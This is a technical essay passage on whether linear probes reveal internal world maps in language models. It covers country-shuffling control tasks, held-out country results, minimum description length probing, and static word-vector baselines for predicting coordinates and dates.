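The misses are identical for any arrangement of the countries. Let *G* be a table with a row for each place and a column for each country, holding the memberships, and let *S* hold the distance in degrees that each country moves. The false labels are *Y* + *GS*. If weighted sums of the activations recover the memberships exactly, then *G* = *AB* for some table of weights *B*, and adding *BS* to the old probe gives

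$$(Y + GS) - A(W + BS) = Y - AW$$

The probe makes the same errors on the false map as on the real one. Real activations satisfy *G* = *AB* only approximately, and a ridge penalty slightly favours the map that needs smaller weights, but neither changes the argument much if the country features are strong.

The probe fails only when a whole country is missing from its training data. Without any Japanese cities, the Japan entry is 0 in every training row, so the labels do not constrain its weight and the penalty sets it to zero. With the average label added back, the probe places every Japanese city at the average position of the Brazilian and French cities, 16° north and 25° west, near Cape Verde.

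### A control that moves whole countries

This suggests a control task better suited to coordinates than the full shuffle that Liétard and colleagues used. Hewitt and Liang gave each word type one random label, and for coordinates the country can take the place of the word type. A researcher would

1. compute each country's centre from its training places;
2. deal the centres out again at random among the countries;
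3. move every place with its country, keeping its offset from the centre;
4. fit a new probe to the moved places, choosing λ afresh, and score it on the usual held-out places;
5. repeat with several random deals and average the scores.

Mehrafarin and Konstas did something similar with positions in a chain of reasoning. No published study of coordinate probes appears to have moved whole countries in this way, so the expected results are based on argument rather than experiment.

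If the probe scored nearly as well on the moved countries as on the real map, the real score would show little more than that the activations identify countries. The language model might still have a map, because a model with an excellent internal map could also have strong country features, which would let the probe fit the false arrangement too.

A much lower score on the moved countries would be evidence that the activations already resemble the real map. For example, a village's activation might look half German and half Austrian. On the real map, the probe would place the village between the centres of the two countries, a few hundred kilometres off at worst. If the control has moved Germany to Peru and Austria to Mongolia, the midpoint can be thousands of kilometres from either. The probe does better on the real map because the activations mix up neighbours more than distant countries,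 so the layout would come from the activations rather than the probe. But the mixing could come from shared vocabulary, such as the German language, so the control would not settle whether the layout is more than word association.

If the score were low on both maps, the activations would not identify the countries well in the first place.

The nearest published demonstration is in *Position* (Altmeyer, Demetriou and colleagues, 2024), written partly in response to the Llama-2 maps. They took the places in Gurnee and Tegmark's world file that belong to the ten highest-ranked football nations, and passed a table of the places' properties through a small untrained neural network. A ridge probe on the network's hidden layer drew a rough but recognisable world map. They conclude that such patterns are unsurprising. But the inputs included the coordinates, with some noise added, and many columns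 of random numbers. The experiment therefore shows that a probe can recover a map from an untrained network that received the coordinates as input. Testing whether a probe can make a map from country labels would have required leaving out the coordinates and keeping only the nation as a category.

To remove country information, Barenholtz fitted a linear map from country labels to each model's activations, subtracted the map's predictions, and trained a new probe on the remainder. On Llama-2-7B, R² for latitude and longitude fell from 0.88 to 0.01 or less. The result would be much the same if the model had a true map, so it doesn't prove that the probe had relied on bare country labels. A country's label determines its position, so subtracting everything the label predicts also subtracts the country's place in any internal layout. Even a perfect probe could not then score above 0.04, because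 only variation within countries remains, and that makes up just 3% to 4% of the variance in coordinates.

The remainder is more informative about what the model has besides country labels. Within countries, the new probe's predictions correlated with the true positions at 0.55 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude. (Squaring 0.55 and multiplying by 0.04 gives about 0.01, which agrees with the R².) Features that encode only country membership would give a correlation of zero. So Llama-2 holds some finer information about location, although this could also be membership, in provinces or language areas.

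### What the probes did without a country

Gurnee and Tegmark answered their own objection by leaving out whole blocks of data. They trained one probe without places in France, another without places in Japan, and so on, and scored each on the missing block. For the other datasets, the blocks were states, boroughs, centuries, decades and years. They also ran a version that left out every entity of one type, such as natural landmarks. The scores are proximity errors on Llama-2-70B, averaged over blocks or types. Lower is better, and a random prediction scores 0.5.

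| Dataset | Block | Block in training | Block left out | Type in training | Type left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World | Country | 0.071 | 0.164 | 0.113 | 0.147 |
| United States | State | 0.121 | 0.188 | 0.173 | 0.203 |
| New York City | Borough | 0.262 | 0.433 | 0.266 | 0.322 |
| Historical figures | Century | 0.115 | 0.119 | 0.149 | 0.149 |
| Art and entertainment | Decade | 0.105 | 0.122 | 0.159 | 0.271 |
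| Headlines | Year | 0.182 | 0.200 | 0.144 | 0.219 |

Leaving out a country more than doubled the error on world places, while leaving out a century barely changed the error on historical figures. Gurnee and Tegmark conclude that generalisation suffers, especially for places, but is "clearly better than random".

Random guessing is easy to beat, though, because a probe with only country features places the missing country near the middle of the others, which is a fairly good guess by this measure. Consider a timeline from year 0 to year 100, with deaths spread evenly along it and a probe that always guesses 50. For someone who died in year 10, the guess is 40 years off, and half of the people on the timeline died closer to year 10 than that. For someone who died in year 40, only a fifth died closer to the true year than the guess. The average over everybody is 0.375. For a map whose places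 follow a bell curve in both directions, the same calculation gives (1 − 1/√5)/2, or about 0.28.

Real places are much more clustered than that, so 0.28 is only a rough guide to the world map, but an error of 0.164 is far less impressive next to 0.28 than next to 0.5. Gurnee and Tegmark do not report a score for a fixed guess. For New York City, the probe probably barely generalises. Leaving out one of the five boroughs shifts the middle of the remaining data away from it, so a fixed guess would do worse than 0.28, and the probe's 0.433 may be no better. The results for historical figures are the strongest evidence against an imposed layout. If each century had separate, unrelated features, the error on a held-out century would be about 0.375, but the probe's error was 0.119.

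Larger language models did not clearly improve predictions for places in held-out states or countries. From the 7-billion-parameter model to the 70-billion one, the error on states in the training data fell from 0.144 to 0.121, but the error on held-out states only fell from 0.192 to 0.188. For held-out countries, the error was 0.170, 0.156 and 0.164 in the three models. One explanation is that the larger model is better at recognising which state a place is in, which does not help a probe that was not trained on that state.

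### The right direction at the wrong distance

Gurnee and Tegmark plotted the predictions for each held-out country and found a pattern that the average error doesn't show. The probe tended to place the country in the right direction from the centre of the map but at the wrong position. They take this as "weak evidence" that the model has learned relative positions and that the probe memorises the conversion from the model's coordinates to human ones.

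They also admit that a hierarchy of membership features could explain the result, and some arithmetic supports them. Suppose each activation contains a country feature and, equally strong, a feature for the wider region. Japan is missing from the training data, but China (35, 105) and South Korea (36, 128) are there. The probe can divide their longitudes between the regional weight *v* and the two country weights, 105 − *v* and 128 − *v*. A very small ridge penalty selects the division with the smallest sum of squares:

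$$\min_v \; v^2 + (105 - v)^2 + (128 - v)^2 \quad\Rightarrow\quad v = \tfrac{105 + 128}{3} \approx 78$$

The same step gives a latitude of 24. A Japanese city activates the regional feature and a country feature with no weight, so the probe places it at 24° north, 78° east, in central India. That point is in almost exactly the same direction from 0° north, 0° east as Japan, but only a little over half as far away. In general, the probe places a missing country with *k* neighbours in the training data *k*/(*k* + 1) of the way from zero to the neighbours' average.

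So two levels of membership reproduce the pattern of correct direction but wrong distance. The model in this example has some geographic knowledge, because it groups Japan with its neighbours, but the position of East Asia relative to South America comes from the labels. Holding out the whole region would also remove the neighbours that help the probe place Japan. When Barenholtz held out whole continents, Llama-2's predictions were worse than a constant guess.

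### Does rotating and scaling a map count as drawing it?

If the model had its own map, the probe would still have to convert it into degrees. That would not create the map, just as turning a sketch map to face north and working out its scale does not draw it. In two dimensions, the conversion takes four numbers: an angle, a scale and a shift in each direction. Allowing a slant and different scales in the two directions raises that to six, which three countries not on a line are enough to fix. A map imposed by the probe takes two numbers for every country, or about 400 for the world. Because the conversion has so few numbers to set, the labels would be a tool for reading the map, and the positions of the remaining countries would test whether the map is there.

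Besides rotating and scaling, a linear probe chooses the two directions, in a space of up to 8,192 dimensions, along which it reads latitude and longitude. If the countries have independent features, one pair of directions gives the real map, another gives a map with Japan in South Africa, and there is a pair for every other arrangement.

The held-out countries give some indication of how much the labels supplied. If the probe had learned only a six-number conversion, leaving out one of about 200 countries would hardly change it, and the probe would place that country almost as well as before. Instead, the error rose from 0.071 to 0.164, so the probe memorised more about the world than one rotation and one scale. It could have memorised a separate position for each country, or a conversion that varies from region to region. The second would fit the claim in *Symmetry in language statistics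 shapes the geometry of model representations* that models represent geographic maps as curved sheets. According to that paper, the activations also contain "overtones", finer patterns across the same map, which a linear probe can add up to flatten the sheet. A probe that had never seen one region might fail to flatten the sheet there.

Holding out a century added only 0.004 to the error for historical figures, so a single conversion from the model's timeline to calendar years may be nearly enough. This is an easier test than placing a missing country at the edge of a map, because the training data still included the centuries on either side.

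The choice of coordinates also belongs to the experimenter. jacob_drori (2024), in *There is a globe in your LLM*, a short forum post, trained linear probes on Llama-3-8B-Instruct to predict three coordinates for each landmark, as a point on a globe:

$$x = \cos\varphi\cos\theta, \qquad y = \cos\varphi\sin\theta, \qquad z = \sin\varphi$$

The globe predictions missed by 535 miles on average, measured straight through the earth. Since a globe could be fitted to the same data as the flat maps, a good flat map does not show that the model stores latitude and longitude as such. The globe isn't better evidence for an internal map either, because a probe could build it from country features by assigning each country three numbers instead of two. The post also dropped about 7,000 of the 40,000 landmarks because the model named the wrong country for them when asked, and that filter would help a probe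 that relied on country membership.

### One kind of place, tested on another

The columns for entity types address a different worry. Llama-2 might have one direction for the latitude of cities and an unrelated one for the latitude of lakes, and a probe trained on both could add them up. If so, a probe that had never seen a lake would fail on lakes. It mostly didn't: on world places the error rose from 0.113 to 0.147, and on historical figures, where the types are presumably occupations, it did not rise at all. (The scores with the type in training differ from those in the block columns partly because Gurnee and Tegmark never left out a type that made up most of a dataset, such as populated places.)

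Art and entertainment did worst, going from 0.159 to 0.271. The rank correlation stayed high, so the probe put the works in roughly the right order. Gurnee and Tegmark suspect it got the overall level wrong because songs, films and books have different spreads of dates. If books in the dataset are older than songs, a probe trained without books would date them too late.

These results are good evidence against separate coordinate systems for each type of entity, but they are weak evidence on whether the probe imposes the map. Tokyo and Mount Fuji are both in Japan, so a country feature shared by cities and mountains would let a probe trained on one type work on the other, even if the model did not represent how countries are laid out.

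### The mesh

Gurnee and Tegmark conjecture that the model combines the reference points of their hierarchical mesh "in the same way a linear probe would" to represent absolute position. They expect larger models to have more reference points, use finer scales and place each name more accurately among the points. They have no direct evidence for this, and suggest checking whether a model organises separate place features into a coherent geometry at some identifiable moment during training.

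If a model represented towns as mixtures of reference points, rather than as separate memberships, a probe could place a town between two of those points. A town three-quarters of the way from a reference point at 30° north to one at 40° north might have the mixture 0.25 and 0.75, which a probe would read as 37.5°. If a control moved whole countries, a border town that mixed two of them would land between their false centres, far from its own false position. The more the model relied on mixtures across borders, the further the control's score should fall below the score on the real map.

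*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) points to a known example of such a scheme in neuroscience, the place cells of the hippocampus. Each place cell fires when an animal is in one patch of its surroundings, so the combination of active cells gives the animal's location. If language models do the same, we should expect many features that each cover a small part of the map, and no single feature for latitude.

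Gurnee and Tegmark proposed looking for them with sparse autoencoders, networks trained to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. De Sabbata, Mizzaro and Roitero (2025), in *Geospatial Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, did this for Mistral-7B-Instruct, an open model, using about 20,000 place names from the United Kingdom, Italy and four American states. They measured spatial autocorrelation, which is high when nearby places have similar values, and found features with clear geographic patterns. They used the coordinates only to decide which places counted as neighbours, so no probe could arrange the features on a map. But each prompt also named the province, the state or the country within the United Kingdom, and they expected that to produce some similarity within each area. A feature that responded to the word "Scotland" would form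 a patch on the map, as would any country feature, because places in the same country are mostly close together.

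## Counting the bits: minimum description length as a measure of a probe's effort

Hewitt and Liang's control task shows how much a probe can memorise when its labels are arbitrary, but not how much it stored when it learned the real labels. To measure that, Voita and Titov, in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020), expressed both a probe's mistakes and its complexity in bits and added them up. They applied Jorma Rissanen's 1978 principle that the best model of some data is the one that gives the shortest total description, including the description of the model itself.

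### Sending tags from Alice to Bob

Alice and Bob both have the activations for every word in a text, but only Alice has the part-of-speech tags. She wants to send him the tags in as few bits as possible. Suppose for now that both of them also have the same trained probe, which gives each possible tag *y* a probability *p*(*y* | *x*) based on the activation *x*. Alice can use short codewords for probable tags and long ones for improbable tags. A tag with probability 1/2 then costs 1 bit, one with probability 1/8 costs 3 bits, and one with probability 0.99 costs about 0.014. The total is the Shannon-Huffman codelength, which is accurate to within one bit for the whole message:

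$$L_p(y_{1:n} \mid x_{1:n}) = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log_2 p(y_i \mid x_i)$$

This equals the cross-entropy loss that researchers minimise when they train a classifier. Without a probe, Alice could use a uniform code over the 45 tags, which takes log₂ 45, or 5.5 bits, per word. For the 950,028 training words in the Penn Treebank, that comes to 5.2 million bits.

Bob cannot train the probe himself, because training needs the tags. If Alice sends him the weights first and then the tags, the message is a two-part code. The probe in Voita and Titov's main experiment has two hidden layers of 1,000 units and about 2.07 million weights. At the usual 32 bits per weight, sending the weights would take 66 million bits, nearly 13 times as many as the uniform code needs for the tags.

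### Paying for the weights, or for the time it takes to learn them

Most weights don't need 32 bits of precision. In the variational code, Alice and Bob agree beforehand on a prior α, a probability distribution over the weights. Training then produces a second distribution β, which gives a range for each weight instead of a single value. The codelength is

$$L^{\text{var}} = \mathrm{KL}(\beta \,\|\, \alpha) + \mathbb{E}_{\beta}\big[L_p\big]$$

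The first term is the number of bits needed to encode the weights, and it grows as β becomes narrower or moves away from the prior. With a bell-shaped prior of mean 0 and standard deviation 1, a weight that has to be 0.5 to within about 0.01 takes 6 bits. A weight that has to be 0.5 to within about 0.5 takes 0.6 bits, and one that can be anything the prior allows takes none. The second term is the Shannon-Huffman codelength of the tags, averaged over weights drawn from β. Training minimises the sum of the two terms, so it makes a weight more precise only if that saves more bits on the tags than it adds for the weight. Voita and Titov used a version that also removes whole hidden units.

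With the online code, Alice never sends any weights. She and Bob agree on the probe's design, its random starting values and the training procedure. She sends the first 0.1% of the tags with the uniform code, and both of them train a probe on those. Their probes are identical, so she can use hers to encode the tags up to 0.2% of the text. They then retrain on everything sent so far, and continue to 0.4, 0.8, 1.6, 3.2, 6.25, 12.5, 25, 50 and 100%. If block *i* ends at word *t_i*, there are *S* blocks and *K* possible tags, the total is

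$$L^{\text{online}} = t_1 \log_2 K \;-\; \sum_{i=1}^{S-1} \log_2 p_{\theta_i}\!\left(y_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}} \mid x_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\right)$$

The online code counts the probe's description length indirectly. If the probe needs many examples before it predicts well, the early blocks take nearly as many bits as they would without it. Voita and Titov take the probe's codelength to be the online codelength minus the codelength of the same tags under a probe trained on all of them. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) represents this difference as the area between the loss curve and its final level, so a simple model is one that needs few examples.

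Alice sends only tags, but the excess bits can be counted as describing the weights because Bob can repeat the training at the end and get the weights too. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for networks that fit their training labels almost perfectly, the excess bits are on average at least the description length of the trained weights.

### The control task in bits

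Voita and Titov used the same ELMo model to rerun Hewitt and Liang's tagging task and its control, which gives each word type a random tag. Layer 0 holds ELMo's fixed word vectors. Accuracies are percentages on the test set, and codelengths are in kilobits.

| Layer | Accuracy, real | Accuracy, control | Variational, real | Variational, control | Online, real | Online, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
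| 0 | 93.7 | 96.3 | 163 | 267 | 173 | 302 |
| 1 | 97.5 | 91.9 | 85 | 470 | 96 | 515 |
| 2 | 97.3 | 89.4 | 103 | 612 | 115 | 717 |

On layer 1, the two accuracies are less than six points apart, but the control code is more than five times as long as the real one. The variational code is 1/60 the length of the uniform code for the real tags and 1/11 for the random ones. On layer 0, the probe is more accurate on the control task than on the real one because a fixed vector identifies the word, which always determines the random tag but only usually determines the real one. Selectivity would be negative there, but the control code is still much longer.

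Part of that gap comes from the labels, whatever the activations contain. No code can compress random tags below the information in the random draws. If the text has 40,000 distinct words and each random tag carries about 4 bits, for example, Alice has to send at least 160,000 bits, so the control code has to be long. The length of the real code on layer 1 is more informative, because it is only about half that minimum. If those figures are roughly right, the probe did not learn the real tags by storing a separate arbitrary tag for every word, as it had to in the control task.

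Pruning also left a smaller probe for the real task than for the control. Each probe started with 1,024 inputs and two hidden layers of 1,000 units. On layer 1, the variational method kept 664 inputs and hidden layers of 55 and 35 units for the real task, or about 40,000 weights. For the control, it kept 824 inputs and hidden layers of 272 and 260 units, or about 307,000 weights.

Both codes favour layer 1 over layer 2 for the real tags. Accuracy can't settle the order, because layer 1 led by 97.48% to 97.31% with one random seed and layer 2 led by 97.48% to 97.38% with another. Hewitt and Liang's selectivity had favoured layer 2 for the linear probe. A selectivity computed in bits would also favour layer 2, since the control code is longer there. Voita and Titov expected this, because the control task tests how well an activation identifies the word. The real task's code doesn't need a control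 subtracted, since it already accounts for the probe's complexity.

They repeated the experiment with one or two hidden layers of 1,000, 500, 250, 100 or 50 units, which gave ten settings. On layer 0, accuracy was higher on the control task than on the real task in eight of the ten settings, but the control code was always longer. On layer 1, the real task's variational code stayed between 82 and 85 kilobits and its online code between 87 and 96. The control task's codes varied much more, with the variational code ranging from 468 to 648 kilobits and the online code from 477 to 790, and the narrowest probes had the longest codes. Codelength is therefore stable where the activations have a strong regularity that probes of every size can find.

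A comparison with untrained layers was less clear-cut. Voita and Titov kept ELMo's word vectors, replaced the layers above with random ones, and compared the two models on seven language tasks. For parts of speech on layer 1, the trained model scored 97.8% and the random one 95.7%, with variational codes of 209 and 273 kilobits. The code for the fixed word vectors was 483 kilobits, so even random mixing of neighbouring words helps a great deal. On coreference, the task of deciding whether two phrases refer to the same thing, the two types of code gave opposite results for layer 2. The variational code was shorter for the random model, at 54.3 kilobits against 56.8, but the online code was shorter for the trained one, at 55 against 65.

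### What a latitude probe costs

Latitudes are continuous, unlike tags, which come from a fixed list. *The Rediscovery Hypothesis* (2021) notes that the method needs categorical labels and so does not apply directly to a probe that predicts distances. One solution is to divide the map into cells and predict the cell, though this ignores which cells are neighbours. The other is to base the code on a Gaussian distribution, which *Revisiting minimum description length complexity in overparameterized models* (Dwivedi, Singh and colleagues, 2020) treats as equivalent to fitting a linear model with Gaussian errors. The figures below are calculated for such a code, not measured.

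Suppose Alice rounds each latitude to an agreed precision and encodes it with a bell curve of variance *s*² centred on the probe's prediction. The average cost is ½ log₂(2π*es*²) bits plus a constant that depends on the precision. Without the probe, she can only centre the curve on the average latitude, and *s*² is the full variance of the latitudes. The probe leaves a share 1 − R² of that variance. The constants cancel, and the saving is

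$$\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2 \frac{1}{1 - R^2} \quad \text{bits per coordinate}$$

An R² of 0.75 halves the typical error and saves 1 bit. The R² of 0.88 that Gurnee and Tegmark's linear probe reached on Llama-2-7B saves about 1.5 bits. Both figures assume that the errors follow a bell curve. An error of five standard deviations would add 18 bits, so a few towns placed on the wrong continent can cancel much of the saving.

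Alice also has to send 4,096 weights for each coordinate. A common rule uses ½ log₂ *n* bits per weight, because *n* examples can determine a weight only to within about 1/√*n* of its natural scale. The rule gives 7.5 bits per weight for 31,700 training places and 5.7 bits for 2,820, the size of Liétard and colleagues' training set. The table gives total bits for one coordinate.

| Training places | Saved on the labels at R² = 0.88 | Charge at ½ log₂ *n* per weight | Charge with a ridge prior |
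|---|---|---|---|
| 31,700 | 48,500 | 30,600 | 11,800 |
| 2,820 | 4,300 | 23,500 | 3,700 |

By the common rule, on the large dataset the probe saves more bits than its weights take to send. On the small one, with only 2,820 places, the weights take more than five times as many bits as the probe saves, so Alice would do better to send the latitudes themselves. The two amounts are equal at about 19,000 places. The rule also makes Llama-2-70B look worse than the 7B model. The 70B model's probe has an R² of 0.911 and saves 55,300 bits, but its 8,192 weights take 61,200 bits to send.

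However, this charge is too high for a ridge probe. Dwivedi and colleagues point out that the rule holds for a fixed number of weights as the number of examples grows. They find no justification for counting weights when these outnumber the examples, or when the inputs vary much more along some directions than others. A ridge penalty λ acts like a prior that makes large weights improbable. Under that prior, the expected charge is

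$$\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_j \log_2\!\left(1 + \frac{s_j^2}{\lambda}\right)$$

where *s_j* is the strength of the activations along direction *j*. Take four directions with *s*² of 1,000, 100, 10 and 1, and a λ of 10. Their charges are 3.3, 1.7, 0.5 and 0.07 bits, or 5.6 in total. At ½ log₂ *n* per weight, four weights fitted to 1,000 places would cost 20. The weak directions cost almost nothing because the prior already says that their weights contribute little.

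The last column of the table applies this formula to independent entries of equal variance, using the best λ. On the small dataset too, the probe then saves more bits than it takes to describe, though only about 600 more. Dwivedi and colleagues build their own complexity measure from ridge-based codes. For independent entries, it grows in proportion to the number of weights while there are fewer weights than examples, and only logarithmically after that.

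Alice can also send fewer weights. Barenholtz's probe on 300 principal components had an R² of 0.86 for latitude, and Bob can compute the components himself from the activations alone. With 31,700 places, the 300 weights take 2,200 bits by the common rule and shorten the rest of the message by 45,000 bits, a net gain more than twice that of the full probe. If the R² stayed at 0.86 with 2,820 places, the weights would take 1,700 bits and shorten the rest by 4,000.

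### The same probe, sent online

The online code doesn't require choosing how many bits to use for each weight. The number of bits saved on each block depends on the probe's R² on places not yet used to train it. For a well-tuned ridge probe on independent entries, Hastie and colleagues' formula gives that R² for any number of training places. The table uses Voita and Titov's block schedule and assumes that the best possible weights would give an R² of 0.88.

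| Places Bob already has | Places in the next block | Expected R² | Bits saved per place | Bits saved in the block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,980 | 1,980 | 0.35 | 0.31 | 600 |
| 3,960 | 3,960 | 0.60 | 0.66 | 2,600 |
| 7,925 | 7,925 | 0.78 | 1.09 | 8,600 |
| 15,850 | 15,850 | 0.84 | 1.33 | 21,000 |

Including the 200 bits saved on the first 1,980 places, the total saving is about 33,000 bits. A probe with the best weights from the start would save 48,500, so having to learn the weights reduces the saving by about 15,500 bits. Real activations vary mostly along a few directions. If those directions encode latitude, the R² would rise sooner and the reduction would be smaller.

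Memorising the positions of individual places does not shorten the online code, because Alice sends each latitude before the probe trains on it. Near-copies, such as two buildings of one university, are an exception. Shuffled latitudes should take at least as many bits to send with the probe as without it. Blier and Ollivier (2018), in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, ran a comparable test on images of handwritten digits with random labels. Ordinary training can fit such labels, but when Blier and Ollivier minimised the variational code instead, it was no shorter than the uniform code and the weights held no information.

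Description length protects much less against a map that the probe imposes. If the activations identify the country, the probe needs only about 200 latitudes, one per country, which take 1,500 bits by the common rule. Barenholtz's country oracle, with an R² of 0.96, would save 73,600 bits on 31,700 places. A code can therefore be very short even if the model has no arrangement of countries.

Changing the order of the message could help distinguish a geographic layout from separate country features. Alice could send the places one country at a time, with both sides retraining the probe after each one. A probe that relied on separate country features would save almost no bits on each new country, because it would have learned nothing about it. If the activations had a geographic layout, the probe would save more bits as it saw more countries. This would turn Gurnee and Tegmark's held-out-country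 test into a running total of bits saved, although features for wider regions would also shorten the code.

### What the length depends on

A poor choice of prior can make the variational code much too long. Blier and Ollivier found that the variational code for the labels of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, took 89.0 kilobits, while the online code took 45.3. For the handwritten digits, the variational code took 22.2 kilobits and the online code 4.1. Voita and Titov's own two codes mostly agree, and they suspect that the difference came from the particular variational method Blier and Ollivier used.

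A short code is strong evidence of a regularity in the tags, but a long one may only mean that the code was poor, for example because its prior was bad. Only a small fraction of the possible tag sequences can have short codes. If the tags were random and every tag equally likely, the chance that a code fixed in advance would beat the uniform code by at least 20 bits would be less than one in a million. The online code has no explicit prior, but *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) notes that its length depends on the learning algorithm. A badly chosen learning rate lengthens it just as a bad prior lengthens the variational code.

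Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*, object that the ranking of two representations can depend on the size of the dataset. In their example, the label is whether the sum of a hidden subset of a string's bits is odd or even. One representation is the label with occasional errors, and the other is the raw string. With few examples, the noisy label has the shorter code. Once there are clearly more examples than bits in the string, a probe can work out the hidden subset exactly, and the raw string ranks higher.

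Similarly, a language model with strong, clean country features might have the shorter code on 2,000 places, while a model with weaker but finer detail might have the shorter one on 30,000. Whitney and colleagues propose choosing a target loss first and counting only the bits of loss above it. For coordinates, this would measure how many extra bits a probe needs to learn to place towns within, say, 500 km.

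They also warn that the online code varies with the order of the examples when the dataset is small. Voita and Titov's experiments gave stable codes across five random seeds and showed clear differences between layers, but they used 950,000 words. With 2,820 cities, the first block in the same schedule would contain three cities.

The choice of probe family matters too. All ten of Voita and Titov's settings were MLPs with the same kind of hidden unit, so the stable codelength across them doesn't show that a linear probe would give the same length. Belinkov notes that the measure still depends on the probe, the language model and both of their datasets. However, codelengths can be compared directly across families. If a linear probe and an MLP both encode the same latitudes, the shorter code is the better description, and the MLP's million weights lengthen its code only as far as they slow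 its learning.

### Information that is present but expensive

Pimentel and colleagues, who recommend the most accurate probe whatever its size, would object to counting the cost of the probe at all. But the mutual information they want to estimate also limits what any code can achieve, since it is the most that Alice can save per label on average:

$$H(y) - \mathbb{E}[L(y \mid x)] \;\leq\; H(y) - H(y \mid x) = I(y;x)$$

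As the dataset grows, the number of bits per label needed to describe a probe of fixed size falls towards zero. The codelength per label then approaches the loss that Pimentel and colleagues use, so the two methods differ mainly on limited data.

Mutual information doesn't measure how hard information is to use. Whitney and colleagues illustrate this with an intercepted message in code, which has high mutual information with the enemy's plan but doesn't help anyone who can't break the cipher. An activation that only identifies a place is similar. Someone with an atlas could use it to look up the latitude, but a probe would have to learn each place's latitude separately, so the activation would not shorten the online code at all.

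Some evidence also links codelength to a language model's behavior. Belinkov cites a 2021 study by Lovering and others, who found that the easier a property was to extract by this measure, the more often the model's predictions were consistent with it. This is only a correlation, and the property's frequency in training could explain both the ease of extraction and the predictions.

### Description length in 2025 and 2026

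Researchers still use the method, mostly in its online form. *Gender Encoding Patterns in Pretrained Language Model Representations* (2025) uses it to study how language models represent gender, because the results of ordinary probes depend heavily on their settings. Sun, Atanasova and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models*, apply it to explanations that mark the words a model supposedly relied on. Their probe receives the five highest importance scores and predicts whether the model answered from the supplied text or from memory. They report the online codelength in bits per example, alongside a mutual information estimate that they consider prone to overfitting. The two measures showed similar trends, so codelength served mainly as a check.

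No published study appears to have computed a codelength for places or dates. *On the Scaling Laws of Geographical Representation in Language Models* (2024) fitted ridge probes to 39,504 of Gurnee and Tegmark's world places for models of many sizes, and scored them by R² on the 20% it held out. Codelength would be useful for this kind of comparison because larger models usually have longer activation vectors, so their probes have more weights to learn. The online version would only require refitting the same ridge probe on growing subsets of the training places.

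## Scores reachable without the language model: static word vectors and spelling counts

A control task keeps the activations and replaces the labels, but one can also keep the true coordinates and replace the activations with inputs that involve no language model, as Pimentel and colleagues did for grammar with fastText vectors. Barenholtz used fixed word vectors to predict the coordinates of the Llama-2 study's world places and historical figures. Garg used counts of short runs of letters in each name for all six of that study's datasets. Either input explains half or a little more of the variance in world coordinates, so Llama-2's R² of about 0.9 should be compared with 0.5 or 0.6 rather than with zero.

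### Averaging the vectors of a name's words

Barenholtz used static word vectors from GloVe, Word2Vec and fastText, three public sets with 300 numbers per word. He represented a name by the average of its words' vectors, so the vector for "Caspian Sea" is halfway between those for "caspian" and "sea". This method ignores word order and never processes the name as a whole. He fitted ridge probes on the released training items and scored them on the released test items, about 7,000 for each dataset. He left out names with no word in the vocabulary, which were 8% to 15% of places and 2% or 3% of figures.

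R² ranged from 0.50 with GloVe to 0.59 with fastText for places, and from 0.42 with Word2Vec to 0.57 with fastText for year of death. In earlier experiments by Liétard and colleagues, Word2Vec also did about as well as BERT and GPT-2 on cities.

To see what information a probe could be using, Barenholtz looked for words whose GloVe vectors are more similar to the names of places further east, west, north or south. Names of eastern places were closer to British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising", and names of western places were closer to American universities and cities such as "purdue" and "anaheim". Words closer to the names of far southern places included "dengue" and "mozambican". None of these words is a coordinate, but place names' similarity to some of them correlates with a coordinate at up to 0.45. The northern words included "theorem" and "xerox", which he doesn't try to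 interpret.

On the same test items, Llama-2-7B reached 0.88 for both coordinates and 0.78 for year of death, close to the published scores. Pythia-2.8B reached 0.76 and 0.79 for the coordinates and 0.70 for the year. Very little of the advantage over static embeddings comes from having all of a name's tokens. When Barenholtz averaged Llama-2's input vectors over the whole name, before any layer had processed them, he got 0.53 and 0.60 for the coordinates and 0.52 for the year, about the same as the static embeddings. The rest of the gain appears only after the layers have combined the tokens.

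The probe's larger number of weights doesn't explain it either. When Barenholtz reduced the activations to 300 principal components, the same number of dimensions as the word vectors, R² fell by at most 0.02 for Llama-2 and 0.03 for Pythia.

That is a better check than the one in *On the Scaling Laws of Geographical Representation in Language Models*, which found that R² on world places rises steadily with model size. Larger models have longer activation vectors, so the paper had to rule out vector length as the cause. It concatenated each activation with a copy of itself and found slightly lower scores. But the copy gives a linear probe nothing new to fit, because *w*₁·*x* + *w*₂·*x* = (*w*₁ + *w*₂)·*x*. A probe on the doubled vector has more weights but the same capacity, so the experiment could not have detected an effect of capacity.

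### One vector for each place

An average of word vectors can't distinguish two towns with the same name or link a name of several words to a particular person. Barenholtz therefore added Wikipedia2Vec, which learns one fixed vector for each Wikipedia article. Training adjusts an article's vector to predict both the words around links to that article and the other articles it is linked with. The table covers only the test items that have such a vector, which are 5,984 places and 4,707 figures.

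| Input to the probe | R², latitude and longitude | Median error, places | R², year of death | Median error, figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, average of words | 0.48, 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.54 | 175 years |
| fastText, average of words | 0.59, 0.62 | 3,038 km | 0.62 | 160 years |
| Wikipedia2Vec, average of words | 0.61, 0.66 | 2,879 km | 0.65 | 150 years |
| Wikipedia2Vec, article vector | 0.79, 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.80 | 109 years |
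| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77, 0.81 | 1,192 km | 0.74 | 124 years |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89, 0.90 | 758 km | 0.82 | 84 years |

The article vectors match Pythia on coordinates and come within the margin of error of Llama-2 on year of death. Barenholtz concludes that fixed associations can reproduce most of the probes' performance, given the right referent.

The article vectors match Pythia on R² but not on distance, since Pythia's median error is half as large. If two predictors have the same total squared error, the one with the smaller median error must make larger errors on other towns. So Pythia probably places most towns fairly well and a minority on the wrong continent, perhaps because it mixes up places that share a name. The article vectors never mix up such places, but their predictions are imprecise for nearly every town, so a map drawn from Pythia would look much sharper.

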